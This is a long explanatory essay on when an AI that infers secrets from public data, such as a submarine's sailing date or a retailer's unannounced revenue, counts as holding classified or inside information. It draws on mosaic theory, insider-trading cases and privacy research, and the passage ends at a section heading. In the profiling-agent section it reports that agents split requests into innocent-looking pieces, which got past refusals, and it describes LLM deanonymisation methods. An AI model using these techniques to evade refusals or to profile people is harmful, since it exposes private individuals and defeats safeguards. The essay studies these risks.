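# When AI aggregation of public data amounts to possessing secrets

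## The question and the kinds of secret it concerns

Many facts that governments and companies keep secret leave public traces. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads enough of these traces can sometimes work out the secret. Long before AI, securities regulators and intelligence agencies had to decide whether to treat a person who assembled a secret from public material as having acquired the secret or as having only done good research. AI makes the problem more pressing, because a model can read far more than a human analyst and will do so for almost anyone who asks.

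Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the submarine case, somebody asks a model when a particular navy submarine will next leave port. The model uses position signals broadcast by tugs and other ships, job advertisements from contractors around the harbour, and satellite images that anyone can download. It predicts that the submarine will sail on the morning of the 14th. In the retailer case, an investor asks a model for a retail chain's revenue in the quarter that just ended. The model produces a figure from public web data, such as the prices, stock levels and customer reviews on the chain's site.

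Both answers are true. The navy has classified its sailing schedule, and the retailer has not yet announced its results. But every input was public, and nobody at the navy or the retailer disclosed anything. Has the model, the person who asked, or the company that runs the model acquired protected information?

Such an answer involves both aggregation and inference. Aggregation is gathering separate items of information into one place without adding a conclusion. In the submarine case, it produces a folder of tug positions, advertisements and images, perhaps in chronological order. Inference is drawing a conclusion from the gathered items that none of them states, which here is the date. The folder can be worth protecting even if nobody has yet inferred anything from it, because it saves the next reader most of the work. US officials have a separate rule for classifying such folders, which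 they call compilations. The date is a harder case because it wasn't in any of the items.

Inference also differs from the usual ways in which secrets get out, because it does not depend on the holder's own copy. A leaker has access to the secret under a promise of confidence and breaks the promise. A hacker breaks into the place where the holder keeps it. A model that has memorised a leaked document repeats words from the holder's files. In the submarine case, the model could have reached the 14th even if the navy had never written its schedule down, because it inferred the date from the movements of tugs.

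The answers may look identical, though. A model could answer "the 14th" because it worked out the date or because it read a stolen schedule posted on a forum, and one has to know what the model read to tell which. There are also mixed cases, in which a model makes a real inference but from confidential inputs. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, describes AI agents that pool data from several live business deals in one shared store, where a model might infer relationships between deals that it should have kept apart. The submarine and retailer cases leave out this complication.

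### Four kinds of protected information

Material nonpublic information (MNPI) is the American term for roughly what European and British lawyers call inside information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) takes its definitions from case law. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding whether to invest, and nonpublic if investors in general have not had access to it. The restrictions on MNPI protect ordinary investors against people who trade on privileged access or in breach of a confidence.

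Classified information is material that a government has formally marked for protection because its release could damage national security. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) quotes the US statutory definition, which covers material "designated and clearly marked or clearly represented" as needing protection against unauthorised disclosure. Classification is meant to keep this material from people, organisations and foreign states that might use it to harm the country.

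Restricted Data is a separate US category for nuclear information. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* defines it as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, so the restriction applies to everyone who lacks a clearance.

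A trade secret is business information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The formula for Coca-Cola is the usual example, but customer lists and pricing plans can qualify too. The law protects the owner against rivals, employees and foreign governments that use what Congress called "improper means". In GovInfo's text of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, these include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy.

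These labels apply to a fact in different ways, and the differences bear on the model's answer. Ordinary classified information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. An official has made that decision about the navy's schedule but not about the model's sentence, although both contain the same date. Whether information is MNPI depends on what investors already have, and in the retailer case they have the web pages but not the revenue figure. The retailer might also call that figure a trade secret, but a trade secret must not be "readily ascertainable through proper means". If any competent model can compute the figure from the web, the model's success is evidence that the figure is no longer a trade secret. Congress also expressly provided that improper means do not include independent derivation, which is working out the information oneself from lawful sources.

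Restricted Data differs from the other kinds of secret. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that it is "born classified", meaning that it becomes Restricted Data as soon as someone originates it, without any official's decision and even if the government does not own or control it. A private person can therefore create Restricted Data. On that reasoning, a model that derived a weapon design from physics textbooks would be in a much worse position than one that derived a sailing date by the same method.

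### The two uses of "mosaic"

Securities lawyers and intelligence officials both describe what happens in the invented cases as a mosaic, a picture whose individual tiles show little.

The mosaic theory gives securities analysts a defence for trading on conclusions they have pieced together from public facts and immaterial nonpublic ones. The SEC endorsed the practice in 2000 when it adopted Regulation FD, a rule against companies tipping off favoured investors. A company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, without the company's knowing it, that fact completes a mosaic that is material as a whole. The SEC even said that analysts provide a valuable service when they reach material conclusions from details that would mean little to an ordinary investor. But a company may not disclose a material fact by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, and Michael and colleagues warn that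 a single piece that is both material and nonpublic can undermine the defence. They consider satellite images, app usage and card spending normal material for a mosaic. Traders call these alternative data, meaning data from outside company reports that help to predict a company's results. Michael and colleagues also expect language models to amplify the method by finding patterns across large and disparate data sets. On this view, the retailer case looks like permitted research that was unusually successful.

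Government lawyers use the mosaic theory to argue that they must withhold an apparently harmless record because a hostile reader could combine it with others. The argument comes up most often under the Freedom of Information Act, the US statute that lets people request government records. It is not new. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recounted in an opinion that William Webster, then director of the FBI, had published an article in 1982 about "Operation Mosaic", a test concerning seemingly innocuous information released under the Act. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005; abstract reposted by Free Government Information), the legal scholar David Pozen traced the later history and found that agencies pressed the argument harder after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He thought it "essentially valid" but complained that agencies had applied it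 in unfalsifiable ways, and he wanted judges to examine it more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial that insignificant facts may become significant together, but controversial to use that observation to justify withholding information, silencing a speaker or collecting data on citizens.

The Pentagon made an AI version of the argument in the summer of 2026. The office of its Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work before mass production. On July 30 it took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed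 profiles of American vulnerabilities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied, in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that all the reports were unclassified, so the ground for withholding them was unclear. Critics in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) suspect the real aim is to escape oversight. The office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

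The stated fear has some basis, since the reports describe what went wrong with particular weapons in testing, but the removal was a weak response to it. On August 17 the files still opened for anyone who knew the address, and POGO has posted its own copies. Any foreign state that wanted the older reports has had many years to download them. No official these outlets quoted gave an example of a profile that an AI system had actually built, which is Pozen's complaint.

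The word has opposite effects in the two fields because they are concerned with different harms. The SEC objected to selective disclosure because a privileged few profited from their access to insiders and not from "skill, acumen, or diligence". An analyst who works out the revenue figure through diligence has therefore done nothing objectionable, however valuable the figure is. A navy has no reason to care how an enemy learned the sailing date, because an enemy who worked it out honestly can wait outside the harbour just as well as one who stole it.

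Neither use quite answers the question about possession. The analyst's mosaic theory is about who may trade. The government's mosaic argument is mostly about which pieces of information to release, and it leaves open the status of the whole once an outsider has compiled it from pieces that are already public. The closest parallel to the submarine case is the use Jaffer mentions, in which the government invokes the argument to try to silence citizens who would otherwise have a right to speak.

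### What the label brings with it

If the model's answer counts as protected information, people can go to prison over it. Congress has forbidden gathering, receiving or transmitting information related to national defence, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the penalties include death in some cases.

In finance, the label alone settles less. Michael and colleagues break insider trading into five elements: (1) the purchase or sale of securities (2) on the basis of information (3) that is MNPI, (4) in breach of a duty of trust or confidence and (5) with a culpable state of mind. Calling the revenue figure MNPI settles only the third. An investor who reads the figure but doesn't trade has not committed insider trading. In the retailer case, even an investor who buys shares has not broken anyone's confidence. Courts have developed the duty of trust or confidence in a line of leading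 cases, but Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case about trading by or through an AI model.

The position changes if the system was given the secret itself. *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, an analysis by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, warns that a firm that trains a system on MNPI and then uses it to trade may face liability even if no human trader saw the data. People may also use a model as cover. *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, by Axelrod and Engelmyer, describes a hypothetical person who already has inside information, asks an AI system about the company's stock, and later argues that the trade was based on the system's analysis. More people will have a reason to make this argument if courts treat inferred conclusions as harmless.

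Handling rules can bind a firm even if it has done nothing with the information. US broker-dealers and investment advisers must maintain policies against the misuse of MNPI even if nobody trades on it. A fund that treated its model's revenue estimate as MNPI would have to decide which staff could see the estimate and keep records showing that the others had not seen it. The law is stricter for Restricted Data, because any access requires a security clearance. An AI company whose model had written such data into a chat log would have to ask whether its engineers were allowed to open the log.

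The two cases differ most clearly in their duties to report. Under Regulation FD, a company that gives material nonpublic information to market professionals must generally publish it. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must publish simultaneously. If it was unintentional, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official learns of it or until the next day's trading opens on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The rule doesn't cover the retailer case, because it binds the company that made the disclosure and the retailer made none. But its remedy is to tell everybody, and telling everybody when the submarine sails would cause the harm that the navy classified the schedule to prevent. A duty to report in that case would have to be a duty to tell the navy in confidence.

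## How AI works out hidden facts from public ones

The arithmetic for working out a hidden fact from public ones is old and mostly simple, and an example with two coins and another with a payroll are enough to introduce it. A model that predicts when a submarine will sail has far more data, but it relies on the same arithmetic and can make the same mistakes.

### Facts that appear only in combination

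If two fair coins are tossed, a person who sees either coin alone learns nothing about whether they match, because the chance of a match is still 50%. A person who sees both knows the answer. If that answer were secret, an official who reviewed each coin separately would correctly find that neither gave it away, but would reveal it by clearing both for release.

The government's mosaic argument is mathematically sound. Documents that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together, and reviewing each one on its own, however carefully, cannot detect this. But most pairs of documents do not combine this way, and an agency that believes its records do should be able to tell a judge, at least in private, what they reveal together.

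Payrolls are a more realistic example. A firm reports that it pays its ten employees a total of 820,000 dollars a year. One of them leaves, and the next report gives a total of 730,000 for the remaining nine. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the person who left earned 90,000, provided nothing else changed between the two reports. If one of the nine had received a raise of 5,000 in the meantime, the person who left was really earning 95,000, and an analyst could not detect the mistake from the totals.

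Statisticians call the same trick database reconstruction when somebody applies it to a whole table. Suppose a statistics office publishes some average ages for a street with four residents, two women and two men. All four residents average 40, and the two women average 30. Both men and one woman have jobs, and those three average 45. Three residents own their homes, and they average 40.

The office published only averages, but all four residents' ages can be worked out from them. The residents' ages sum to 160 and the three workers' to 135, so the woman without a job is 25. The women's ages sum to 60, so the other woman is 35. The owners' ages sum to 120, so the one person who rents is 40, and this must be a man because neither woman is 40. The men's ages sum to 100, so the other man is 60.

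Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that sufficiently accurate counts about groups can reveal the individual records behind them. Suppose a database holds one yes-or-no entry for each of *n* people, and an attacker can ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". With enough questions, the attacker can rebuild almost the whole database unless the answers contain errors of roughly the square root of *n*, or about 100 for 10,000 people. After its own staff rebuilt individual records from the tables it had published for 2010, the US Census Bureau added random errors to its 2020 census statistics to guard against this.

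### Weak clues and false confidence

Most public clues are much weaker evidence than a subtraction. A tug moving at an unusual hour makes a submarine's departure somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it. Weak clues can accumulate, though, and Bayes' rule shows how much each one adds. An analyst starts with the odds on a hypothesis before looking at the evidence, then for each independent clue multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

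Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance that the submarine will sail on the 14th, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then finds ten clues, each three times as likely to appear if the submarine sails that day as if it doesn't. One clue would raise the probability to about 3%. Ten clues multiply the odds by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, which brings them to about 596 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.8%.

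That calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and public clues about one place often aren't. A tug booking, a road closure by the harbour and an advertisement for temporary dock staff may all have the same cause, such as a visiting cruise liner. If the ten clues overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, they multiply the odds by 81 instead of 59,049. The probability is then about 45%, but an analyst who treated all ten as independent would report near certainty.

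Misjudging the strength of the clues can similarly distort the estimate. If each of the ten clues is only 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, rather than three times, then even fully independent clues raise the probability from 1% to only about 37%. Hardly anyone can tell by looking at an odd tug movement whether it deserves a factor of 3 or 1.5.

These errors usually produce false confidence, although an over-cautious analyst could make the opposite mistake and treat ten separate clues as four. News sites rewrite each other's stories and databases copy from other databases, usually without saying so, so two clues with the same origin look independent unless someone traces them. Searching makes the bias worse. A model that looks for signs of a departure on the 14th will retrieve pages that fit the 14th, and it may never see the pages that fit the 20th just as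 well. Each additional page then raises the model's stated confidence, even if the page adds no new information.

Differential privacy, the scheme behind the Census Bureau's random errors, limits how far a publisher's statistics may favour one version of a person's record over another. No result may be more than e^ε times as likely under one version as under the other, where e is about 2.718 and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). When the ratios from several releases are multiplied, their epsilons add, so each release uses up part of a fixed total that statisticians call the privacy budget.

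In these units, a clue with a ratio of three counts for about 1.1, so the ten clues about the submarine would total 11. A publisher with a total budget of 1 could never release that much. If a reader already knew everyone else's record and initially gave some claim about the last person a 1% chance, no combination of that publisher's releases could raise it above about 2.7%. This protection makes the published figures less accurate. A firm that wanted to hide the 90,000 salary would have to blur its payroll totals by an amount comparable to the salary, and the more totals it published, the more it would have to blur each one.

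The privacy budget is the clearest proof that small disclosures accumulate, because it assigns each one a number and the numbers add up. But it offers the navy little help, since differential privacy works for a publisher that controls the whole data set and can track what it has released. Tug operators, contractors and satellite companies publish data independently, and nobody tracks what the combined data reveals about the submarine.

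### Agents that profile people

Researchers would have trouble testing a model on a real sailing schedule, because they would need the schedule to check the model's answers. People are easier to study because they can consent and others can check the facts about them.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that both inference and aggregation can expose a person who has never used a model. A model may infer a precise location from a seemingly anonymous photograph. Aggregation can do harm without any inference. In a real example they give, ChatGPT's "deep research" tool found the name of somebody's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. That matters because websites ask security questions about pets' names when people have lost their passwords.

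The same authors reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. Inference, aggregation and leaks through AI agents together made up less than 8%. There is therefore less evidence on the abilities that matter here than the size of the field suggests.

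*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal information by how much work it takes to get. A search engine can find what a page states outright, such as an email address. A language model can also infer what a single text implies. In an example the paper borrows, a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and remembers coming home from school to watch *Twin Peaks*. From these details and another about shopping, a model concludes that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. "Aggregated mosaic information" takes the most work, because an agent has to assemble it from several sources, none of which contains it alone.

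Their example of a mosaic is an anonymous academic who posts a masked acceptance email from a conference, calls it a "first paper", and elsewhere praises the food near campus. The platform displays the city, the city has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers, so the agent infers a name. This inference can fail because the agent takes "first paper" to mean that the person is the first-named author. Many people are third author on their first paper, and in that case the agent would identify a colleague.

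Chen and colleagues built and tested an agent that starts from a person's full name and main affiliation. It searches the web, discards what looks irrelevant, keeps a file of facts, and uses the gaps in the file to decide where to look next. They ran it on 30 computer scientists who agreed to take part, and human reviewers checked every fact it returned. Human experts did the same search task for comparison.

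| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Average time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | none reported |

The agents found far more than the experts did but made mistakes that the experts did not. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones. The GPT-4.1 version produced the longest and worst profiles, with about 21 false statements per person. Its accuracy ranged from about 21% in one category of information to 100% in others, so a reader who knew only the average would trust some parts of the profile far too much. The agents did better than the experts with photographs, and the Gemini version supplied a correctly matched picture in 83%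 of cases, compared with 40% for the experts.

Without web access, none of the five language models that Chen and colleagues tried got more than 7% of its facts right, which is good evidence that the agents were not relying on memorised biographies. The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-4o with ordinary web search and a reasoning mode returned about nine facts per person at 92% accuracy, while inside the agent it returned 70 at the same accuracy. Testing a model in its ordinary chat window can therefore badly understate what somebody could do with the same model and some extra programming.

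The refusal rates support the same conclusion. Google's deep research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused to profile any of the 30 people, while the agent running on the same model refused 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but their design suggests it is probably that the agent divides the job into small requests to score a snippet or extract a detail, each of which looks innocent on its own. The model is then in the same position as the official in the coin problem, who reviews one coin at a time.

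The 93% figure comes from profiles of academics, who were chosen because they leave an unusually rich and well-structured public record. The paper describes this as a worst case for privacy, and people with thinner or messier records should be harder to profile. The figure also combines facts stated outright on some page with conclusions the agent drew across pages. It shows that an agent can gather information accurately on a large scale, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of inference alone, which one would expect to be lower given the arithmetic of overlapping clues.

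Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive they would find each kind of exposure. Participants rated the assembled mosaic as significantly more invasive than an inference from one source. But when asked whether looking into public information invades privacy, their answers were spread across the whole scale, from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". They objected to the result but disagreed about whether anyone had done wrong in reaching it. Much of the disagreement over the submarine and retailer cases follows the same pattern.

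### Matching anonymous accounts to their authors

A profiling agent begins with a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) instead begins with a pseudonymous account and treats anonymity as a matching problem. The task is to find the real person behind the account, or another account by the same person on a different site or from an earlier period. The paper also covers the search from a known person to an unknown pseudonymous account. Older attacks did not affect most pseudonymous accounts. The paper argues that language models can now do every step without human help, from picking out identifying details in ordinary prose to searching millions of candidate profiles and reasoning about whether two accounts belong to one person.

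The last step has to be extremely reliable, again because the prior probability that any one candidate is the right person is so low. Suppose a model compares one anonymous account with a million candidates and wrongly accepts only one stranger in 100,000. It would produce about ten false matches and at most one true one, so anyone who picked a match at random would accuse the wrong person about ten times out of eleven.

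A good system ranks its candidates and can decline to answer when several look equally plausible. Whether it declines in such cases matters more than how often it is right when forced to choose. Readers should therefore judge it by the share of its asserted matches that are correct, which depends on how many candidates it searched and whether the true author was among them. If the person behind an anonymous account has never written anything under a real name, every confident match is false.

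A false match is also hard for outsiders to expose, because the real author has good reasons not to come forward and the person wrongly named can seldom prove that they didn't write the text. Similarly, navies will not normally confirm or deny a guess about a submarine.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 a model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked out something about the US National Security Agency (NSA) that cryptographers had wondered about for 25 years. The case is unusually useful because anyone with a computer can check the answer.

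Websites and software makers use digital signatures to prove that a message or program really came from them. ECDSA, the most widely used signature method based on elliptic curves, relies on equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that nearly every value of b should be secure, as far as anyone knows, but that somebody could in principle deliberately choose a b that makes the curve weak. The US standards agency NIST published its recommended curves in 2000. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each of them, and *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the NSA gave no explanation or justification for the seeds.

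A designer derives b from the seed with a hash function, a fixed public procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. The NSA therefore could not have picked b directly, but it could have tried vast numbers of seeds and kept one that happened to give a weak curve. Cryptographers had reason to consider this possibility, because many of them believe the NSA planted a backdoor in another NIST standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

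The only explanation from inside the agency came from Jerry Solinas, who had worked there for many years. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote to ask him where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that they were hashes of a joke in English, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor the colleague who had written the code remembered the details, and they had found no archives that would help. Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to whoever could recover the method. People searched for the sentence, including some who worked at Anthropic, but nobody found it.

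An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke. The model had the answer in under 30 minutes. Not mentioning the joke may have helped, but the story had been on the public web for years and the model may well have read it in training.

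Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises Anthropic's account of the steps. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the ordinary random-number generators that came with the C programming language in the 1990s. These generators multiply a number by a constant, add another constant, keep the remainder after a division, and repeat. The output looks random to a casual reader but contains patterns.

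Claude wrote a program to look for such patterns in the seeds. Each seed has 160 bits, or five blocks of 32, and the program found that in some seeds every block began with a zero. Anthropic put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810. One of the C functions, lrand48, produces only 31 bits at a time, so it would always leave a zero at the start of each block. Taken at face value, this observation would raise a 1% hunch to about 98%. But it wasn't enough on its own, because a program that scans for many patterns will eventually find a rare one by chance.

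The seeds of the NIST curves over prime numbers, the most widely used ones, contain fewer of the generator's bits. Claude recovered the missing bits with a standard mathematical tool for this kind of problem. This type of generator runs backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could then step it back to its starting number, which was a reading of the computer's clock. All ten seeds for prime curves, five in the NIST standard and five in a related industry standard, come from clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

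Anyone can now run the process forwards. Valsorda (2026) wrote a separate program to do this and lists the results in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. If the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd batch of 20 bytes is the published seed for P-256, one of the most heavily used curves. Valsorda paid out the bounty, and the Anthropic team gave it to the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, which brought its value to $36,864.

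The method reproduces all ten seeds, which is almost certainly not a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and every matching batch was among the first 7,026 in its run, which gives roughly 440 billion combinations of starting time and position. The number of possible 160-bit seeds has 49 digits, so the chance that any of these combinations would reproduce one given seed by luck is below one in 10^36.

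The origin of those seeds is settled, and it strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the NSA chose them innocently. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves that required about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that an agency free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had barely 2^30. That is about a trillion times too few, which rules out this particular technique. Anthropic concludes only that the findings make a deliberate backdoor much less plausible.

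The generator produced about twice as many usable seeds as the standards contain, and nobody knows why the program skipped the rest. For P-256, the 876th batch would have worked as well as the 1,842nd, which was used. Valsorda considered a bug in the original software but found no explanation that fully fits. Anthropic's account of the seeds for the little-used binary curves offers a plausible guess about four of them. They lead back to a date in February 1984 that seems impossible, but doubling the clock reading gives April 17, 1998, so the program may have halved the clock reading. One binary-curve seed remains unexplained.

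Claude worked out the true answer from numbers that NIST had printed in a public standard 26 years earlier. It did not need the NSA's record, which the insiders had failed to find. A spy who had questioned Solinas in 2014 would have gotten a false answer.

It is unclear how far this success carries over to other secrets. Cook points out that the search relied heavily on brute force, with some cleverness in choosing which possibilities to try, and that it does not mean language models threaten encryption. A model can make any number of wrong guesses at a problem of this kind because the computation rules them out before anyone acts on them. But without the navy's own schedule, the only way to check a predicted sailing date is to wait until the 14th. Until then, the person who asked for the prediction cannot tell whether it deserves 45% confidence or 99.8%.

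## What counts as nonpublic in insider-trading law

Public companies usually announce their figures about a month after the quarter ends, so an investor who asks a model for the retailer's revenue soon learns whether the answer was right. Anyone who has the correct figure before the announcement can make a great deal of money from it. Insider-trading law, which courts developed for company directors and stock analysts, determines whether they may do so.

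American and European lawyers would mostly agree about the retailer case, but for different reasons. In the United States, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the trader got the information, and the word "nonpublic" matters less than one might expect. The definition of inside information matters more in EU and UK law, so lawyers there have had to decide how to treat valuable conclusions drawn from public facts.

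### The American offence

Congress has never expressly banned insider trading. In 1934 it prohibited "manipulative or deceptive" practices in securities trading, and in 1942 the SEC used that provision to issue Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. As Manabat notes in *Artificial Insider*, the rule doesn't mention insider trading either. The courts developed the offence from the ban on fraud, so the SEC or a prosecutor has to show that the trader deceived someone entitled to honesty.

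Liability for trading on material nonpublic information (MNPI) requires a breach of duty and a culpable state of mind. Under the classical theory, a company's officers and employees owe the duty to its shareholders and must disclose what they know or abstain from trading. Under the misappropriation theory, an outsider owes the duty to whoever entrusted them with the information. The Supreme Court adopted this theory in 1997 in the case of O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. O'Hagan bought options on Pillsbury shares and made more than $4 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had abused his access to a client's confidential information.

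An earlier defendant, Vincent Chiarella, had learned his secret partly by inference. He worked for a printer that produced takeover documents, and the bidders left the companies' names blank until the final night. Chiarella deduced the names from the rest of the text, bought shares and made more than $30,000. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. A prosecutor today would argue instead that he had cheated his employer and its customers. Having to deduce the names would probably not protect him, because he deduced them from papers he held in confidence.

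Neither theory covers the investor in the retailer case, because nobody entrusted the investor with anything. A court could find the revenue figure material and nonpublic and still conclude that the investor deceived no one.

### The mosaic cases

The mosaic theory comes from a different situation, in which an analyst talks to an executive. The executive owes shareholders a duty, so the courts had to decide how much he could tell the analyst.

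The optical company Bausch & Lomb's new soft contact lens had pushed its share price to $194.75 in January 1972, but contamination reports and new competitors then brought the price down sharply. On March 15 and 16, the chairman, Daniel Schuman, met several analysts and told them that lens sales had flattened out and that two new products would be late. The SEC sued, and in *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Bausch & Lomb, Inc* (1976), Judge Robert Ward of the Southern District of New York found these remarks immaterial. The analysts already knew about the lens's problems, and the company had expected the two late products to bring in only about $1 million of the quarter's $43 million in sales. Ward thought an executive could let a skilled analyst pick up "pieces of a jigsaw puzzle" that would mean little to an ordinary investor.

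Ward held that Schuman did disclose material inside information once. On the afternoon of the 16th, Schuman heard a rumour that the company had leaked an earnings forecast of $0.60 a share. He telephoned the analyst David MacCallum, whose own estimate had started the rumour, and ended up giving him the company's real range of $0.65 to $0.75. The Second Circuit agreed on appeal in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977) that this was material inside information, but it also upheld Ward's refusal to issue an injunction because Schuman seemed unlikely to do it again.

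Another analyst in the same case, Lewis Sanders, did almost what the model does for the retailer's investor. He came to his meeting with Schuman on March 15 with his own estimate for the quarter, $0.75 a share. Schuman, who had received the company's internal forecast of $0.74 two days earlier, declined to comment. If Schuman had told him the number, it would have been inside information. But Sanders had come within a cent of it by his own analysis, and the SEC did not claim that anything unlawful had happened in that meeting, even though his firm went on to buy 850 shares.

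The law firm Wachtell Lipton told its clients within days that Ward had approved the "mosaic" theory. Its *Discussions With Securities Analysts; The Bausch & Lomb Decision* (1976) said, too optimistically as it turned out, that an executive speaking in good faith could discuss practically anything short of a specific earnings estimate or similarly dramatic news, such as a mineral discovery.

The Second Circuit's *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980) concerned a company that sold cigarettes, J&B Scotch and Alpo dog food. Its earnings had fallen badly in the spring of 1972, and it had not yet disclosed this when the analyst Peter Barry telephoned its head of communications, Daniel Provost, on July 10. Provost confirmed that Scotch sales were slowing because customers had stocked up earlier, and that a rival dog food was hurting Alpo. He also mentioned that the company would publish preliminary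 earnings in about a week. Barry had never known the company to do that, so he correctly deduced that the figures would be poor.

On July 17 another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked the chief financial officer, Ralph Moore, whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. Moore grudgingly said yes and asked him to keep it confidential. The company published the figures the next day.

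The Second Circuit held that the July 10 conversation was immaterial and the July 17 one was material. On July 10, analysts already knew about the Scotch and the dog food, and Provost had put no numbers on either problem. His remark that preliminary earnings would be released soon added little, since the share price had already been falling for two weeks. Two of Barry's clients, who together held more than 600,000 shares, heard his conclusion and sold none. Provost also had no reason to think the remark revealed anything important, because it was significant only to someone who believed, as Barry did, that it was unprecedented. Moore's answer on July 17, by contrast, was about earnings themselves, and his request for secrecy suggested that they were worse than the market expected. A stockbroker who spoke to Cummins promptly sold 1,800 shares.

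The court admitted "considerable room for doubt" about July 17, since Cummins and Barry had sent their firms substantially the same message a week apart. The company was liable only for the conclusion that its finance chief had disclosed. The court did not treat conclusions like Barry's as public, writing that a skilled analyst could combine trivial details with published facts into a mosaic that "reveals material non-public information". On that wording, an inferred conclusion can be MNPI even though the person who inferred it has done nothing wrong.

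### Why possession is not enough

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court made the underlying principle explicit in *Dirks v. SEC*. Raymond Dirks, who analyzed insurance companies, heard from a former officer of Equity Funding of America that the company had invented much of its wealth. Dirks found employees who confirmed the story and tried to persuade the Wall Street Journal to print it. He also told clients, and five investment advisers among them sold more than $16 million of the company's shares before the fraud became public. The SEC censured him because it believed that anyone who knowingly received material nonpublic information from an insider had to publish it or refrain from trading.

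The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view for assuming that all traders must have equal information. Possessing nonpublic information does not by itself create a duty to disclose it or refrain from trading. A person who receives a tip inherits the insider's duty only if the insider broke it by giving the tip and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. An insider breaks the duty only if he gains personally from the disclosure, but Dirks's informants wanted to expose a fraud. The Court quoted a former SEC commissioner who preferred policing insiders and their conduct to "policing information per se and its possession". It also worried that the SEC's rule would inhibit analysts, whose job is to "ferret out and analyze information".

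A model's user can, for all practical purposes, hold a company's secret without owing anyone a legal duty. This is the clearest answer in American law to the question of possession, at least for finance.

*Dirks* left a gap, however, because an executive who briefs a favoured analyst usually gets no obvious personal benefit. As the SEC later acknowledged, many lawyers concluded that such briefings were safe. In 1991 the SEC settled a case against an officer who had allegedly tipped analysts to protect his own reputation, which was a strained theory of personal benefit. Regulation FD closed the gap in 2000 by giving companies a duty to publish that applies whether or not anyone gains personally.

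### Rajaratnam and the case for giving the theory up

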